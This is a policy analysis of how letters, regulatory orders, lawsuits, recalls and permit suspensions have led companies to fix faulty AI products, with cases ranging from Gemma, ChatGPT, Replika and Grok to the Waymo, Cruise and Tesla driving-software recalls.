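Embarrassment at launch is a slightly better explanation. Google withdrew a three-week-old feature, much as Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day. But MyCity stayed online, though it was only about six months old when the story broke. Adams had promoted it heavily, and embarrassment may have kept him from taking it down, since that would have meant admitting that his project had failed. Mamdani could close it and blame the previous administration.

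The cost of the fix matters roughly as the cost-of-delay model predicts. Google and Apple gave up features that brought in little or no money directly, and two missing search summaries cost Google almost nothing. Meta had more to lose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions to make them as engaging as possible. Meta took nine months to announce that it would shut teenagers out. MyCity doesn't fit this pattern, because switching it off would have saved money. Even a cheap fix gets made only if somebody loses by waiting, and the city had no competitors its users could switch to.

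Who was harmed, and whether they could do anything about it, may also matter. The BBC had an audience and a brand to defend. Gemini's critics included one of the most followed people on X. MyCity's errors, by contrast, threatened workers' tips and tenants' housing, and a tenant whom a landlord had turned away might never have heard of the bot. Patients, too, might not know that a search summary had wrongly reassured them. Children had just as little power over Meta, but senators and attorneys general took up their cause.

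The facial-analysis audit doesn't fit this explanation well, since the women whom the software misclassified were mostly not its customers. The audit may have made up for this by ranking competing products on the same test, which gave the businesses paying for the software a reason to compare suppliers. With so few cases, all of them well known, the evidence can't separate the effect of this ranking from that of the private warning or the companies' own plans to improve.

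## Do letters, orders and bans from authorities bring fixes?

How much an authority can do for people harmed by an AI product depends on its legal powers. A company doesn't have to comply with a legislator's letter. It must answer a regulator's formal request for information, and can usually be fined if it doesn't, but the request can't force it to change its product. A binding order can require it to change the product or halt it. A block on access doesn't need the company's cooperation, because internet providers or app stores can carry it out.

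### A senator's letter to Google

At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google executive about Gemma, a family of small models whose weights Google publishes. Gemma had invented a child rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Blackburn then learned that, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma invented a relationship with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign and linked to news articles that didn't exist.

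Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, asking for answers by November 6 on how this had happened and what Google would do to remove the material. Blackburn also urged Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Blackburn published the letter on October 31. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025).

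Google instead said it acted because people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Google acted that evening. The letter very probably prompted the removal, although Starbuck had also sued Google the week before.

The removal did little to fix the fault. VentureBeat noted that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) reports that Google told her all large language models make things up and that removing Gemma from AI Studio reduced the risk enough. Blackburn replied that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which Google could not reach. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question.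 So Google could evidently prevent this answer, though one question can't show how often Gemini defames other people.

Blackburn's letter had no legal force, but Google responded the same day because it had little to lose by doing so. The company earned little from letting people try a free model on a developer website, and Blackburn sat on the committee that had just questioned its executive. Google did not offer what she wanted most, a model that no longer made such claims, which would have required more of the company.

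### Questions that a company must answer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a stronger tool in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It also asked how they make money from users' attention and approve the characters that the chatbots play. The companies had 45 days to reply after receiving the orders, PPC Land reported.

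The FTC issued these orders under a power meant for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so it could not use them to make anyone change a chatbot. One commissioner, Mark Meador, said in an FTC statement that the agency "should not hesitate to act" if later inquiries found violations. To carry out that threat, the agency would first have to finish a study, for which it had set no timeline, according to Lennett, and then open a case.

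Several companies added protections around the time the FTC issued its orders. eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* mentions Meta's new limits for teenagers and OpenAI's plans for parental controls, which the companies had announced before the orders. They may have expected an inquiry, or they may have been reacting to that summer's lawsuits, letters and press reports.

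The inquiry more plausibly influenced Character Technologies. On October 29, 2025, a few days after the replies were due, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations on its service, Character.AI. It mentioned questions from regulators as one reason. But bereaved families were also suing the company, and a day earlier senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The inquiry probably contributed to the decision, but nobody could say how much.

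A company can also decide not to answer. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring a binding information request and £700,000 for having no age checks. If those amounts are typical, a company with something to hide has a reason to stay silent, because the fine for not answering is much smaller than the fine for the violation.

### Orders in Italy and Ireland

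The clearest early cases of binding orders come from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. Its powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR covers personal data and wasn't written specifically for chatbots, so the Garante had to object to them on data protection grounds.

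Replika is an app in which people talk to an artificial companion. On January 12, 2023, *Vice* reported that some users had complained of unwanted sexual advances from the companion. On February 2, the Garante ordered the developer, the US company Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had no age check and did not block users who said they were minors. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply.

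Within days Replika stopped having erotic conversations with anyone, in any country. This went further than the Garante had asked, since its objection concerned children and vulnerable people. Many adult users were furious. In March Luka restored the function for people who had joined before February. The timing suggests that the order may have prompted the removal, but the complaints in *Vice* would also explain it, and Luka's chief executive said that the company had never intended the app for erotic talk.

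The Garante did want age checks, but these took much longer. In June 2023 it agreed to let the service return if Luka met certain conditions, including an age gate. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still deficient. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, calls age verification the most immediate test for companies of this kind. The order quickly changed Replika's conversations, but even after two years it had not brought effective age checks.

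ChatGPT's suspension in Italy was shorter, and the demands were more specific. On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. In its March 30 order, the Garante mentioned the leak but also objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

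OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. In mid-April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI met enough of them to resume service on April 28, four weeks after the block began. It had written a fuller privacy notice, added a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and required users in Italy to confirm their age.

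These changes were real but easy to make, and OpenAI made some of them for users all over Europe. Users confirmed their age by clicking a button. OpenAI offered to delete false information about people who complained, but told the Garante that it could not yet correct it. ChatGPT later made the same kind of error when it claimed that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

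Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court and got X to limit Grok's training data without needing a ruling. The commission leads oversight of X's compliance with EU privacy law because X's European headquarters is in Dublin. In May 2024, X began training Grok on Europeans' public posts unless they opted out, and in late July users noticed the default setting. In early August, the commission asked the Irish High Court to suspend the practice. On August 8, X agreed in court to stop using posts it had collected from May 7 to August 1. On September 4, X made that promise permanent, and the commission dropped the case.

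That took about two weeks from the day users noticed. The court never decided whether X had broken the law, and the following April the commission opened an inquiry into X's use of posts for training. Outsiders also had no way to check what Grok had already learned from the posts. Still, breaking a promise to a court can bring penalties for contempt, which makes it a stronger commitment than a promise to a newspaper.

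### Companies beyond the regulator's reach

Clearview AI, a US company, had much less to lose in Europe than OpenAI and X, which had customers, staff or assets there. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them, as the *New York Times* revealed in January 2020. In November 2021 France's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview did not reply. The authority fined it €20 million in October 2022 and added €5.2 million the following spring for 52 days of continued noncompliance, at €100,000 a day.

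Authorities in Italy, Greece and the Netherlands also fined the company, and the fines total more than €90 million. Clearview argued that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The company is not known to have paid. The Dutch authority resorted to considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly still use it. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so no order to the company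 could stop others from running copies.

A lack of local offices doesn't fully explain this. DeepSeek had none in South Korea either, yet in February 2025 it suspended new downloads there on the advice of the privacy regulator, named a local representative and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later. In Italy, DeepSeek later agreed with the competition authority to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. It may have come to care more about its reputation abroad, or found these demands easier to meet.

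When a company won't cooperate, a government can block access to its product. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, once X had assured them that it had added safeguards. A block hurts the company only if it values the market, and determined users can get around it with software that hides their location. It also does less to protect victims in the country than users there, because a user abroad could still request a fake nude image of someone in Jakarta whose photo was on X.

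| Case | Public date | Pressure | First action | Effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's false claim about Blackburn | October 31, 2025 | Letter, same day | Same day | None known |
| Replika and minors | January 12, 2023 | Order, February 2, 2023 | Within days | Not by April 2025 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 20, 2023 | Order, March 30, 2023 | March 31, 2023 | Partial, April 28, 2023 |
| X posts used to train Grok | Late July 2024 | Court application, early August 2024 | August 8, 2024 | Same day, if X kept its promise |
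| DeepSeek in Italy | Late January 2025 | Order, January 30, 2025 | App gone from stores by January 29 | None known |
| Clearview AI in France | January 2020 | Order, November 2021 | None known | None known |

Companies that responded to an order did so quickly. In the two Italian chatbot cases, though, the first action was to stop or limit the service, which a company can do overnight. Fixing what the authority had objected to took far longer.

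### The investigations of X since February 2026

Ofcom and the European Commission, the EU's executive, both opened formal investigations of X in January 2026 over sexualized images that Grok generated. In both cases, the authority had strong powers and the company had already acted.

Ofcom sent binding information requests to X in the week after it opened its case, and more followed. On February 3 it warned that such investigations typically take months. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from X, or to make internet providers block the site. But Ofcom called a block unlikely, because the legal bar is high and a block would affect freedom of expression.

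The requests turned up an unreported fault. In some circumstances, X's age gates let accounts see pornography without proof that their owners were adults. X changed the age gates immediately when Ofcom raised this. In its update of October 14, 2026, Ofcom said it would therefore stop pursuing the child-protection part of the case for now, without a finding, and concentrate on illegal content.

This is the best evidence in the case that an investigation can bring a fix without a ruling. Ofcom knew about the fault, X did not have to fear bad press over it, and the change followed directly. Ofcom also rewarded the cooperation, in line with Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. But the fault was narrow and probably easy to repair, and Ofcom noted that it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The harder question, whether X did enough to stop illegal images, was still open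 nine months after the investigation began.

Ofcom has seen a similar split in how X handles complaints about hate and terror content. X now reports to Ofcom on this every quarter. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report showed that X was reviewing such posts faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X was taking down illegal ones.

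The Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment for Grok before adding Grok to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

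That case was still open on December 3, 2026, more than ten months after it began. The next formal step would be preliminary findings, to which X could reply before any decision or fine. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in November (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). On December 3 it issued them against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the X case took as long as Meta's, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the late summer of 2028. The Commission may well move faster on images whose illegality few people dispute. It could also accept remedies from X and never rule, an option that PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*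 mentions.

### Washington's objections

The US government has been trying to weaken this enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, mainly because X's blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pushing for censorship. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, and the head of the CCDH, the nonprofit that later counted Grok's images.

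X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and on September 24, 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a department official who accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against US companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

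It is hard to tell whether the pressure has slowed the Grok case. The Commission has not stopped acting against US companies, since it issued its findings against Meta ten weeks after the Justice Department's intervention. But it could be choosing its cases more carefully, and outsiders would not see the ones it decided not to bring. Even if the pressure has not affected the Commission, X's managers have less reason to fear the next fine if they expect Washington to get it reduced or annulled.

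### Whether the threat is enough

On one view, the threat of enforcement prompted the fixes in these cases, and a ruling would have added little. X changed its age gates and stopped using Europeans' posts before any court or regulator had ruled against it, and Google acted in response to a letter. By the time an authority has gathered evidence and heard the company's defense, a chatbot may have gone through several versions, so a ruling mostly describes a product that no longer exists. A regulator that settles quickly can also move on to the next case.

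The opposing view is that threats lose their effect if regulators don't carry them out. A company that thinks an investigation has a one-in-five chance of ending in a £50 million fine should be willing to spend up to £10 million to avoid the fine. If it then sees case after case end without a fine and lowers its estimate to one in fifty, it should be willing to spend only £1 million, even though the regulator's powers haven't changed. Vergnolle similarly argues that if the Commission can't secure real consequences under the DSA over sexual images of children, platforms will have little to fear over disinformation or addictive design, where the law is less clear.

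X's checkmarks favor this second view. The Commission investigated X for two years before fining it, and X kept the checkmarks as they were. In July 2026, seven months after the fine, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). A plan is not yet a fix, but the investigation had not produced even a plan. The checkmarks also brought in subscription money, unlike the fault in the age gates. Clearview is evidence against relying on rulings alone, since rulings that nobody can collect on did no better than threats.

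The two views fit different kinds of fault. An investigation seems to be enough when the repair costs little and the authority can say exactly what is wrong. When the behavior earns money or is difficult to repair, a company can reasonably wait to see whether the authority will follow through. Grok's images are closer to the second kind. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* could still find dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok.com in June 2026. The images were still there even though SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

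## What changes when the law sets deadlines or lets a regulator stop the product?

Ofcom and the European Commission have investigated X for most of 2026 without deciding whether it broke the law. In November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways about two days after three of its cars drove into a construction zone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could act quickly because driverless cars need its permit to use the road. It can restrict the permit first and leave the company to show that its cars are safe. Chatbots need no such permit in the US or Europe, so they usually stay available while a regulator gathers evidence.

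Companies that run driverless cars in the US must also recall faulty software and report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the most serious within five days. These recalls and reports create dated public records of faults and fixes, which chatbot companies rarely have to produce.

### How a software recall works

A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must then repair it for free. If the defect is in software, the company can usually send the repair wirelessly, without any car having to visit a workshop.

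Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on June 8, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company began sending out new software on June 16, and every driverless car had it by June 29.

NHTSA's letter acknowledging Waymo's recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the repair. That count is useful for ordinary cars, whose owners often ignore recall notices, but less so for Waymo, which owns its whole fleet and can update it in two weeks. NHTSA can investigate whether a repair works by opening a recall query, which may lead to another recall.

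A company can also restrict its product while it works on the repair. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo decided on a recall four days later, but was still developing the permanent repair when it filed the report.

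### Cruise loses its permits

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day, but the DMV later said the company had not shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video about ten days later. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other state too. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar crash.

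The DMV had already asked Cruise that August to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed at once. The move from a request to a suspension resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that the DMV reached one of the harshest sanctions in ten weeks.

Penalties for the incomplete crash reports came about a year after the cars were taken off the road. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, so the new software was never properly tested in public driverless service.

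### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it, so Tesla did not need a driverless permit. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. A month later, Tesla released an update that helped its cars detect emergency lights. NHTSA then asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for the update.

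Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, 28 months after NHTSA opened its inquiry. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to add more prominent warnings and stricter checks that drivers were paying attention. Consumer Reports tested an updated car within weeks and found that drivers could still use Autopilot while looking away from the road or with the cabin camera covered.

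NHTSA closed its inquiry in April 2024 after counting 467 crashes, 13 of them fatal. It immediately opened a recall query because updated cars were still crashing and its own early tests had raised concerns. Owners had to switch on part of the repair and could switch it off again. NHTSA soon identified 20 crashes in updated cars.

The cost-of-delay model predicts a slow, partial fix, since Autopilot helped sell cars and many drivers found the reminders annoying. The lack of a permit requirement probably mattered too. NHTSA can force a recall, but it has to build a case first, and Tesla could keep selling the feature in the meantime.

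### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo repaired a fault in how its cars responded to school buses before it filed a recall. In August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. The new software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case was on September 22. Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a repair without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected car had it by November 17.

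According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. The inquiry may have sped up the repair, but Waymo had other reasons to hurry, because police were issuing citations and its engineers were already studying the problem that month.

The agency's influence on the recall itself is clearer. On November 24, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file one (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo decided to do so eight days later. The school district in Austin, Texas, had no permit it could revoke, but it had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were traveling to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo had done this. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the software repair was enough, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus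 passing* (Axios, 2025).

The cars already had the new software, so the recall didn't change them. But it put on record a date by which the fault was supposed to be gone, so later incidents could be compared with it. The Robot Report found that the Austin district recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured it that the problem was solved. The NTSB is investigating further cases from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair.

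The repair may still have had an effect. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before November 17, 2025, whereas NHTSA could count almost a year of incidents after it, and Waymo's fleet was growing. If, to use invented numbers, there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next nine school months, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned article that summarizes the agency's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If so, the effective fix may date from that spring, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

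### California closes the freeways to Waymo

Waymo had twice restricted its own freeway driving before California intervened. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how it handled planned closures. On May 18, seven more cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo imposed new limits the next day. It resumed freeway driving on June 25, while still sending out the software for the June recall.

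The fault had returned by the fall, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars out of closed lanes, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that construction workers had marked off with cones, according to the recall filing cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Rivers dates this incident to November 9. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5, but the filing puts it after the November 6 update. In a separate incident, shown in a widely shared video, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

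California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars kept entering active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). By the time the order became public on November 17, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance," according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo's city rides continued.

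Two days later Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) noted that Waymo had finished that repair on November 6. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and on November 30 Waymo's only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways.

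California's order stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California. It had no force in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but it is the most likely reason Waymo paused freeway rides there too. Waymo's cars share software across states, and a fault that California has called an imminent hazard is hard to defend in Arizona. Waymo is not known to have stopped freeway service over the eight incidents in October and early November. Cruise had earlier stopped service nationwide within days of a suspension in California. The video and the last three incursions, which showed that the newest update had failed, may also have contributed to Waymo's pause.

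| Case | Public date | Pressure | First action | Effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | October 3, 2023 | Permits suspended, October 24, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | October 26, 2023, by withdrawal |
| Tesla Autopilot at emergency scenes | January 2018 | Federal inquiry, August 2021 | September 2021 at the latest | Not established |
| Waymo, school buses | By October 17, 2025 | Federal inquiry, October 17, 2025 | November 5, 2025 | Not established |
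| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, spring | May 2026 | None known | April 2026 | None; the fault recurred by October |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, fall | About November 10, 2026 | California's bar, November 11, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | By November 17, 2026, by removing the function |

Both effective fixes in the table involved taking cars off the road. Permits let California stop the harm quickly but did not speed up the engineering.

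### The deadlines that apply to general AI products

Legislators have begun to set deadlines for chatbots and image generators too. Most of these deadlines are for reporting an incident to an authority, which a company can do without changing its product.

| Law | Who must act | Duty and time limit | Maximum penalty | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' posts | Remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | About $53,000 per violation | Yes, since May 19, 2026 |
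| EU ban on AI undressing tools | Companies that supply or use such systems | Prevent; no grace period after a fault appears | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Yes, since December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Developers | Report serious incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes; fines possible since August 2026 |
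| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Report within 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread harms | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not in practice; high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
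| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Prevent; safeguards must always be in place | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No; starts January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, called frontier models. SB 53 defines these by the amount of computing used to train them. Under SB 53, a reportable incident must involve something like a death, an injury or a serious loss of control. A wave of fake nude images or a chatbot's bad legal advice would probably not qualify.

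The Take It Down Act requires a platform to delete an image and look for identical copies, but it doesn't require anyone to change the generator that made the image. X would therefore have to remove a reported picture, but Grok could still make a similar one.

The EU ban and SB 243 come closer to a duty to fix. The ban covers AI systems built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual abuse images of children. It also covers general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such use, so a company with such a generator must fix it or stop offering it in the EU. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for users known to be minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

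In August 2026, the European Commission also gained the power to require the developer of a general model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusing. This power is a little like the DMV's, but the Commission has to justify each measure, and developers don't need permission to launch.

### Have the new laws produced any fixes?

So far there is no good public evidence that any of these laws has caused or hastened a fix to a general AI product. Some of them began to apply too late to explain the fixes in the best-known cases. X restricted Grok in January 2026, four months before the 48-hour rule began to apply and almost eleven months before the EU ban did. The outcry over Grok led European legislators to add the ban to a wider package of AI amendments.

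The most likely example of a law prompting a fix is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors, which came 16 days after California's governor signed SB 243. But the law didn't require the company to end those chats. It could have complied by adding reminders and filters while keeping teenagers as customers, and it was under several other pressures at the time.

Evidence about the reporting laws will be slow to appear because outsiders can't see the reports. California keeps individual reports under SB 53 confidential, and its emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. A company could have filed a report and then repaired a model without the public hearing about the report or the repair. Even the summaries will be of limited use for showing whether the law prompted a repair unless they include what the developer changed and when.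 NHTSA's recall reports include these details, and without them nobody could have worked out that Waymo's school bus repair came before the recall.

### Do deadlines reward crude fixes?

Critics object that short deadlines and threats to pull a product push companies toward the fastest fix, which is usually to restrict too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that platforms can't check every claim under the Take It Down Act within 48 hours, so they will delete lawful images to be safe. The act penalizes a platform for leaving an image up but not for wrongly taking one down. The developer of an image generator could similarly comply with the EU ban by blocking all images of people.

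Restrictions can also cause harm. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers are now making the same trips in more dangerous cars. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around road workers on freeways.

The reply is that a crude restriction stops the harm while engineers work on something better, and that losing business gives the company a reason to finish. Restrictions also needn't be very broad. Waymo's flood limits apply only to certain roads in certain weather, and California left the city streets open. Letting the company set the timing doesn't guarantee a more careful repair either. Waymo chose its own date for returning to freeways in June, 17 days after deciding on a recall, and its cars were driving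 in closed lanes again by October.

This reply is convincing for a temporary restriction with a clear test for lifting it, but weaker for the 48-hour rule, because a platform that wrongly deletes an image has little reason to restore it. California has set a test for Waymo without setting a date. According to Potter, the company has to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the DMV lets them back.

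## Do lawsuits and legal threats bring fixes?

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways because the cars need a state permit. People harmed by a chatbot have no such power, but in the US they can sue the developer, or have a lawyer send a letter that makes a lawsuit look likely. How quickly developers make changes in response has depended heavily on who is complaining. A famous actress and the Walt Disney Company each got a change within about two weeks. Parents who sued over a child's death got some changes quickly, but one family waited 13 months for the biggest one, and many other families are still in court.

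### Owners of voices and characters

In September 2023, OpenAI asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to be a voice of ChatGPT, and she declined. On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new version with a voice called Sky, which listeners compared to the AI assistant Johansson had played in the 2013 film *Her*. NPR (2024) reported that Johansson's lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice. OpenAI paused Sky a week after the demonstration.

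The letters very probably contributed to the pause. Sky had been available since the previous September, and Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024) reports that users had often remarked on the resemblance. Johansson said that OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to take the voice down after hearing from her lawyers (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had acted out of respect for her, but had cast a different actress before contacting her. No court decided who was right. OpenAI had four other voices, so it lost little by giving this one up.

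Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter to Character.AI, a platform where people create chatbots and talk to them, on September 18, 2025, according to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025). Character.AI then removed Disney characters, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*. The removal may have been incomplete. Synnistry's *What Disney’s Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*, a weaker source, mentions Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson chatbots that were still there in early October.

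Besides its copyright complaint, Disney's letter cited a report by two child-safety groups that Character.AI's chatbots had engaged in "grooming and sexual exploitation", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Removing the characters kept Disney's brand out of such conversations, but children could still have them with characters that Disney didn't own.

OpenAI responded to the film studios before they had formally asked for anything. It released Sora 2, a video generator, on September 30, 2025, and clips of famous characters spread immediately. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that the company was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on October 3 to give rights holders more control over their characters and to try sharing revenue with those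 who allowed their use. Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* suggests that Altman was anticipating the industry's reaction.

Three days later, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action" (*MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2*, 2025). That was too late to have prompted Altman's promise, though fear of lawsuits might have. Users soon complained that Sora was refusing more requests, but it's unclear how well the new restrictions worked. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October after his daughter objected. The actors' union told NPR (2025) that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material.

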